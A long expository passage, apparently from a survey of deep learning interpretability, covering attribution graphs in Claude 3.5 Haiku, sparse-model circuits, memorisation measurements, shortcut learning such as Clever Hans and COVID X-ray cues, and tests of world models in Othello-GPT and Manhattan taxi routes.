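A network can also look disorganised because researchers chose the wrong coordinates. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used nearly all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that only a few remain when researchers write each number as a power of a fixed base and order the numbers by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents, which the network does with waves as before. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a network that generates images.

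### Attribution graphs

For most of what a language model does, nobody has a formula to look for. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore build the kind of replacement model described earlier, with cross-layer transcoder features instead of MLPs and error terms for what the features miss. With attention proportions and rescaling factors fixed at their values in the original model, the effect of feature s on a later feature t is a product:

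edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

An edge's weight is the sum over all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention. The weights of the edges into a feature, including those from error terms, add up to its net input. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program prunes it. The program scales the weights of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, multiplies the weights along every path to the output, and keeps the nodes with the most total influence. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour. People then group related features by hand.

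*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a more direct parallel route from the Dallas features to "Austin".

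They then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku output "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't have produced this answer. The swap is good evidence that the model can use an intermediate step, but it doesn't show how much that step normally contributes compared with the direct route.

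Haiku's method of addition is less tidy than the small transformer's. For 36 + 59, one path computes an approximate sum, around 92, and another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

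Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Even with 30 million features, the transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. One prompt used odd spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for malware. Almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

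Long chains are less reliable than single links. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the replacement model and the original, and the effects were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar with each further layer. The graphs also don't explain attention. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but omits the induction mechanism that explains the connection.

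### Smaller circuits in sparse models

Weight-sparse training makes a replacement model unnecessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the fewest nodes that could perform it with all other nodes set to their average activations. The nodes were single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and individual connections to the residual stream. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task.

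The circuit that closes a quotation with the matching mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark to the output.

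A circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. This suggests that the circuit could fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, the same as one among 20. As predicted, the model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

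*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones, far more than in ordinary models.

Arora, Wu and colleagues traced neuron circuits in ordinary language models and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. They also found small groups of neurons for the step from a city to its state in the Dallas task. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did substantially worse than transcoder features on all their measures. But they had kept only neurons with activations above a threshold, which may partly explain their result.

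### How much of the computation a circuit covers

Critics object that circuits explain narrow sets of prompts and omit much of what the model does. The studies themselves support this objection. Wang and colleagues generated all their main sentences from 15 templates. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so most of what these components do remains unexplained. Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods are enough to catch the critical failures that behavioural tests miss.

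Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, which researchers study in detail to learn things that hold more widely. The backup heads support this comparison, since researchers later found similar compensation in other models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath also argue from biology when they discuss work by five organisations that replicated and extended attribution graphs. They point out that nobody designed a model's mechanisms, so studying them is closer to natural science than to engineering, and a natural science can make progress with partial explanations.

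Successful predictions about new inputs are a stronger reply. Researchers used the bracket circuit to predict failures on long lists, and the indirect-object circuit to predict that a repeated name would cause errors, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found their examples without the circuit. A single traced circuit can also refute a general claim, such as that language models never reason in steps internally. An auditor who wants to rule out a behaviour needs much more than one circuit, because the model may still produce the behaviour another way when that circuit is blocked.

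## Whether the network learned the rule, the examples or a shortcut

By tracing their network's algorithm, Nanda and colleagues showed that it had learned a general method of addition. Most networks have no such explanation, so people infer what a network learned from the examples it gets right. But a network can get an example right by following the intended rule, recalling a memorised answer, or using a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the situations that matter.

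### What a held-out test establishes

The standard check is to set some data aside before training and measure the network's accuracy on it afterwards. Developers usually set aside two parts. They use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final measurement. If the test set has n randomly chosen examples and the network gets a fraction p of them right, the standard error of its accuracy is

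√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a network gets 900 of 1,000 new examples right, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so its accuracy on similar cases is probably between 88% and 92%. A network that had only stored its training examples would have to guess on new ones, so a good score rules that out.

The calculation assumes that the test examples are independent of the training examples and resemble the cases the network will be used on. If X-rays of the same patient end up in both sets, a network can score well by recognising the patient. A random split also tends to leave any misleading cue in both sets, so a network that relies on the cue can still score well on the test.

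### Networks that fit random labels

Accuracy on the training examples is much weaker evidence. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then trained them again after giving every photograph a random label, which left no rule to learn.

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
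|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The researchers did not adjust the training procedure for the random labels, and training took only a few times as long as usual. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels. Networks also learned labels attached to images of pure noise. A training accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned anything general.

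Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network can fit any labels at all. With n examples of d numbers each, a network with 2n + d weights and thresholds is enough:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ ReLU(a·x − bⱼ)

The weights a turn each input into a single number. Suppose three inputs become 1, 2 and 3, and the thresholds bⱼ are 0, 1 and 2. Only the first hidden unit responds to the first input, the first two respond to the second, and all three respond to the third, so the outgoing weights can be worked out one at a time. Target outputs of 1, 0 and 1 give weights of 1, −2 and 2, and the same method finds weights for any other targets.

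This was a problem for learning theory. One standard guarantee limits the gap between training and test accuracy, and the limit is looser the better networks of a given kind can fit random labels. If they can fit them perfectly, the guarantee allows any gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that if these networks were in effect simple, they should have failed to fit the random labels, yet they succeeded. The usual precautions against memorising did not explain the good results on true labels either. Removing both weight decay and random cropping of the training images lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) still says that networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

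Networks can also learn a rule and memorise examples at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks had learned the pattern in the correctly labelled examples and memorised the randomly labelled ones.

### Measuring memorisation by removing an example

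To find out which examples a network memorises, researchers can leave one out and see whether the network still gets it right. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this definition for example i:

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs that start from different random weights. If networks label an odd photograph of a bobsled correctly 95% of the time when it is in the training set and 10% of the time when it isn't, the photograph's score is the difference, 0.85. A typical bobsled photograph might score 0.01, because networks can learn to label it from the other bobsled photographs.

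Measuring this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each example was present in about 70% of the runs and absent from the rest. This let them use the same runs to produce estimates for all the examples. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

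About 32% of the ImageNet photographs scored at least 0.3. Some were mislabelled, and others showed unusual members of their class. Removing them from training lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image greatly affected accuracy on one test image. In CIFAR-100, removing the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy.

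They argue that this happens because many kinds of object are rare. If a training set contains a single photograph of an unusual bobsled, the network can't distinguish a rare variety from a labelling mistake. Memorising the photograph does little harm if the label is wrong, and helps whenever the rare variety turns up again. Memorisation can therefore help a network generalise, and methods that limit it may do the most harm to groups with few examples.

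However, part of the benefit comes from flaws in the data. The pairs with the strongest effects, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, so the test sets were not fully independent of the training sets. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs looked alike but did not come from the same series.

The network stored the memorised information in its earlier layers. Feldman and Zhang took those layers from a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. With this method, 38 images scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already given the odd images activations close to those of other images in their class, so someone who saw the activations cluster by class might mistake memorised exceptions for a general rule.

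### How much language models memorise

Training a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers usually test whether it can continue a passage from its training data word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduced more of this text when the model was larger, the passage occurred more often in the training data, or the prompt was longer. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

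A correct continuation does not always come from memory. A model that can do arithmetic may complete "2¹⁰⁰ =" without having seen the answer. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore compare the model with a reference model that represents what anyone could learn from text in general. The number of bits that the model has memorised about a text x is approximately

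log₂ max(p_model(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ and the model under study gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the model under study has memorised 80 bits of the passage. It has memorised none if both models give the passage the same probability.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise by training small transformers on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. On real text, performance on new passages began to improve steadily only once the dataset held more information than the model could store.

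If the same rate applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to keep the average passage. This is a long extrapolation, since the models in the capacity experiments had at most 20 million parameters. The average also doesn't show how unevenly a model uses its memory. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorisation scores clustered at the two extremes in every model it examined.

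In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) studied memorisation in 14 models and 200 books. They moved a window of 100 tokens along each book and calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is demanding, because even a model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reach only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. Most models had not memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and the researchers could extract almost all of the Harry Potter book by starting from its first few words.

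The two 2025 studies do not conflict. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their text, and their models, when trained on enough data, completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. Famous books and quotations from them appear on many websites, and the 2022 results suggest that such repetition increases memorisation. A model's performance on a famous text is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles an obscure one.

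### Shortcuts that pass the test

A held-out test can detect memorisation but not reliance on a cue that appears throughout the data. The standard comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. Asking more questions would not have exposed this if the questioner still knew the answers.

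*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network predicted deaths better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs (AUC 0.86 against 0.77). But another system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

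The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A network that had learned the pattern would also do well on held-out patients, because they had received the same care. But a hospital that used the network to decide whom to send home would send home patients like those who had survived only because they were admitted.

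The researchers chose logistic regression for patients because they could correct it by changing one weight, although it had learned the same asthma pattern. They also knew ways to remove the asthma problem from the neural network, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for instance, have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers assumed that the network relied on asthma because simpler models had found the pattern in the data, but nobody had shown that it did.

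Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to 14,199 of the patients. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so a readable model need not be much less accurate on this kind of data. The model showed the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason.

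Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in a lower corner. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and one classifier relied on it to recognise horses. When the researchers erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

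Accounts of this case often omit that the classifier was an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. A neural network trained for the same task did not use the tag, probably because it had already learned about animals from ImageNet. The two scored almost the same on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so the difference could not be seen from their scores. The neural network used a different shortcut, identifying some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that developers had added to make the images square.

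### Marks on radiographs and overlapping words

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 112,120 images without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from scientific articles and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore also predicted the disease.

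The network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size 1,000 times had much smaller effects, so editing the image could not alone explain the change.

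Testing at another hospital is a better check than a random split, but it can also miss shortcuts. Shoulder position differed between infected and uninfected patients in both the American and the Spanish data, so a network that used it would keep some of its accuracy. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data instead. It checks whether networks that respond only to a particular property, such as sharpness, can separate infected from uninfected patients. Networks limited to sharpness or to contrast could do so in one widely used dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had assembled. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcuts were a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found no models fit for clinical use.

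Language models have learned shortcuts too. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence made up of words from the first usually did follow. The researchers wrote pairs in which it didn't, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT was almost always right when the second sentence did follow. When it didn't, BERT was right less than 10% of the time on most types of sentence, although guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

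In a later study, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Copies that got every swapped pair wrong therefore scored about the same on the standard test as copies that got most of them right.

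The most famous example of a network learning a shortcut may never have happened. In the story, an army trains a network to spot tanks, but all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network learns to recognise the weather. The writer Gwern Branwen traced the story back decades and found versions that disagree on the details, but no study behind them.

### Separating the cue from the rule

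All these tests follow the procedure Pfungst used on Hans. The researcher guesses what the cue is, finds or makes inputs on which the cue and the rule give different answers, and compares the error rates. The invented numbers below describe two networks that look for hip fractures in a hospital where most patients with fractures have X-rays from a portable scanner that prints a label on the image.

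| Case (invented numbers) | Share of ordinary test set | Errors, network A | Errors, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, label | 45% | 2% | 7% |
| Fracture, no label | 5% | 52% | 7% |
| No fracture, label | 5% | 52% | 7% |
| No fracture, no label | 45% | 2% | 7% |

Both networks are wrong on 7% of the ordinary test set. Network A is wrong in 2% of the cases where the label agrees with the diagnosis and 52% of the cases where it doesn't. The label agrees in 90% of cases, so the network's overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 52% = 7%. Network A doesn't rely only on the label, because then it would be wrong in every conflicting case.

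The middle rows could also contain cases that are harder to diagnose. A person with a fracture but no label may have walked into the clinic with a hairline crack. The researcher should therefore erase or add the label on the same images and run the networks again, changing patches of the same size elsewhere in the image as a control. If network A's answers change only when the label is changed, the label is the cause.

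### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The procedure has to start with a guess, and heatmaps and similar explanations seem a natural place to get one. In 2022 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted artificial cues in training images, confirmed that networks trained on those images relied on the cues, and applied three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for human concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples.

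The explanations were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. A heatmap can show that the background matters but not that its blurriness does. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use. The experiment shows that finding nothing suspicious in an explanation is weak evidence that a network is sound.

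Explanations can still lead to discoveries. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue strips by having a program group the heatmaps for thousands of images, after people who looked at individual heatmaps had missed them. The method suited the strips because they were visible and always lay at the edge of the image. It is less suited to a blur or a slight change in contrast, which has no particular location.

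### Estimating quality from the weights

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have tried to judge networks without any data. Their method takes the weight matrix W of each layer and calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. In a random matrix these stay within a narrow range. In well-trained networks a few are very large, and the number of eigenvalues of size λ falls off roughly as

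density ∝ λ^(−α)

A smaller α means more very large eigenvalues, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as a sign that the layer has learned correlations in the data. In 2021, they and Tongsu Peng computed scores based on α for hundreds of published networks. Within a series of networks of similar design, the scores correlated well with reported test accuracy. The scores also distinguished well-trained networks from poorly trained ones, which scores based only on the overall size of the weights often failed to do.

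Martin and Mahoney found a limit of their own method when they analysed the networks from a contest on predicting accuracy. α, which measures the shape of the distribution, ranked networks well if they had the same number of layers, but could rank them badly when the depths were mixed. Scores based on size worked well across mixed depths but could fail among networks of the same depth. The method is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one design.

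No score of this kind can reveal a shortcut by itself. The COVID-19 network had the same weights for American and Spanish images, so its score would have been the same for both, even though its performance fell by half from one set to the other.

### Altering familiar problems

Language models are trained on so much text that their developers often can't tell whether it included a particular test question. Researchers therefore change well-known problems and test whether the model can still solve them. In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, so that the original method of solution no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of that drop may be because the new problems were harder. But models sometimes still used the original method, which is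 better evidence of memorisation.

In the same year, Kai Yan and colleagues used much easier problems and found that changing one phrase in questions for primary-school children could lower the performance of leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, by 60%. A person who knew the original question might also miss the change or take it for a misprint, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve the altered problem. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

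A fairer test would add a third set of problems, as hard as the altered ones but unlike anything published. If a model did well on the new problems and badly on the altered ones, the familiar wording would be causing its errors. If it did equally badly on both sets, either the originals were easier or the model had memorised their answers.

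## Whether the network has a coherent model of its domain

A network that neither memorises its examples nor relies on a shortcut can still work in different ways. It may have a world model, which means that it keeps track of the state of its domain, such as the position in a game, and derives every answer from that state. Or it may combine many rules of thumb that each work only in some situations. Both kinds of network can give the same answers on familiar inputs and differ only when conditions change.

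### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flipping any of the opponent's discs they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves. It was not given the board or the rules, yet the researchers could use probes to read the contents of each square from its activations. They then edited the activations so that the probes read a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board.

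Those probes had hidden layers, so they might have computed part of the answer themselves instead of finding it in the network. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes also worked if they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. A disc is black if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player whose turn it is is white. This is exclusive-or with the answers reversed, which no weighted sum can compute. A linear probe for black discs therefore fails on a network that stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs".

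A network can keep a single internal board and still update it with many separate rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found a large collection of local rules in Othello-GPT. One rule applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". A person would use the same rule for every line on the board.

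### Two measures from automaton theory

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, ignoring the discs already played, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

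Like the algorithm L*, their own measures treat two histories as leading to the same state if exactly the same continuations are possible after both. Suppose two-way streets join four junctions in a square, with A and B at the top and C and D below them. A driver can go east or south from A, west or south from B, north or east from C, and north or west from D. A network that always goes south from the top row and north from the bottom row makes only legal turns, even if it does not track which column it is in.

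The compression measure compares the continuations a network allows after two routes to the same place. Starting from A, "east" and "south, east, north" both lead to B, so a network with the right map allows the same continuations after both. The pair scores 1 if the continuations all match and 0 if any differ, such as when the network allows "west" after only one route.

The distinction measure compares routes to different places, here A and B. It uses the shortest continuations that are possible from A but not from B. Those with at most two turns are "east" and "south, east". The table shows an invented network's answers.

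| Continuation | Possible from A | Possible from B | Network allows it after a route to A | Network allows it after a route to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | yes | no | yes | no |
| South, east | yes | no | yes | yes |
| South, north | yes | yes | yes | no |

Recall is the share of real differences that the network recognises. It recognises "east" but misses "south, east", so its recall is 1/2. Precision is the share of real differences among those the network draws. It treats A and B differently for "east", which is correct, and for "south, north", which is wrong, so its precision is also 1/2.

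### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of taxi rides. Another learned from the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third learned from random routes. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

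| Training routes | Legal next turns | Junction found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the street map that the networks' directions implied. Their program kept the real junctions and used real streets wherever it could, adding a new street only when a direction did not fit. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a control, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

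The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours by replacing some turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-route network completed 66% of its trips, compared with 99% without detours. With 10% replaced, it completed 6%. The random-route network still completed every trip with 10% replaced, and 51% of trips with 75% replaced.

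The compression score is a strict measure. The researchers sampled 30 complete continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement gave the pair a score of 0. If each continuation had 50 turns, a network that wrongly ruled out one turn in 2,000 at random would score 0 on more than half the pairs. The random-route network's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a mostly correct map, and that network also handled detours well. For the other two networks, the detour results support the low scores. Their training data included no drivers who had gone off course, but a correct map would have been enough to find a way back.

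On the same measures, Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, and detours hardly affected it. A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and when 10% of its moves were replaced at random, only 5% of its games stayed legal. Earlier tests had not shown this difference between the two versions. In both domains, networks learned the structure better from random or synthetic sequences than from purposeful ones, possibly because expert games and taxi routes leave out so many situations.

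The researchers also gave language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, which tests whether a model treats two sets of statements the same way when they leave the same arrangements open. GPT-4 often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the score is of historical interest.

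### Orbits without Newton's law

A second approach tests what a network does with a new task. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits, but Isaac Newton's laws also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network is more like Kepler or Newton in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

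They then fine-tuned it to output the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. After fine-tuning on a larger set of systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of its predictions. It returned five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

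That comparison is partly unfair, because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so a network that sees only positions cannot work out m₂. But this does not explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces in a way that cancels the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal the masses, and symbolic regression still produced a wrong formula.

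Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so it could return five different formulas for the five samples even if the network's predictions followed no short formula. There is much stronger evidence that the network fails to apply Newton's law.

They ran a similar test on Othello, giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuning networks on 100 labelled examples at a time. A network that represents the board should give the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. It was more likely to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves.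 When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, the boards it got wrong often still had the right set of legal moves. It had apparently learned as much about the board as its training task required.

But the random-label test misses useful knowledge that the trained network had. An untrained transformer scored better on the test, with 0.71 and 0.84, which would mean that learning Othello had made the network's model of the board worse. On a more natural task, deciding which player had more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

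In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, a planet's positions and ten values of the force. The models mostly predicted the remaining values poorly. The researchers did not tell them that the values were forces, so the models had to infer that gravity was relevant as well as apply it.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even perfect behaviour would not be enough to determine how a network is organised inside. Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites. Each picture came from a small network that turned a pixel's position into a colour, and random changes to that network produced the next generation. They trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the first one's output,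 starting from the same architecture with random weights.

Because the only input is a position, each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture. In the bred network, these pictures were symmetrical from early in the network, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides matched only in the final output. Changing single weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing them in the trained network distorted the picture.

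Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do what one part could do, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. Two formulas for the brightness at horizontal position x illustrate the fracture:

brightness = w |x|

brightness = u ReLU(x) + v ReLU(−x)

If w, u and v are all 1, the pictures are identical. Raising w to 2 doubles the brightness on both sides, but raising u to 2 doubles it only on the right.

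The skull might look disorganised only because the researchers examined single neurons and weights, so they also looked at principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions. They found the same contrast. The cause of the contrast is less clear. People chose every ancestor of the bred skull by eye, and symmetry appeared in those ancestors long before the skull did. This selection may have favoured networks that respond to small changes in ways people like. Gradient descent may not be the main cause, because in earlier work the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed picture without human choices.

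### From the skull to language models

Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to large models, citing inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word, and it could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They infer that these models had separate mechanisms for what should be one skill.

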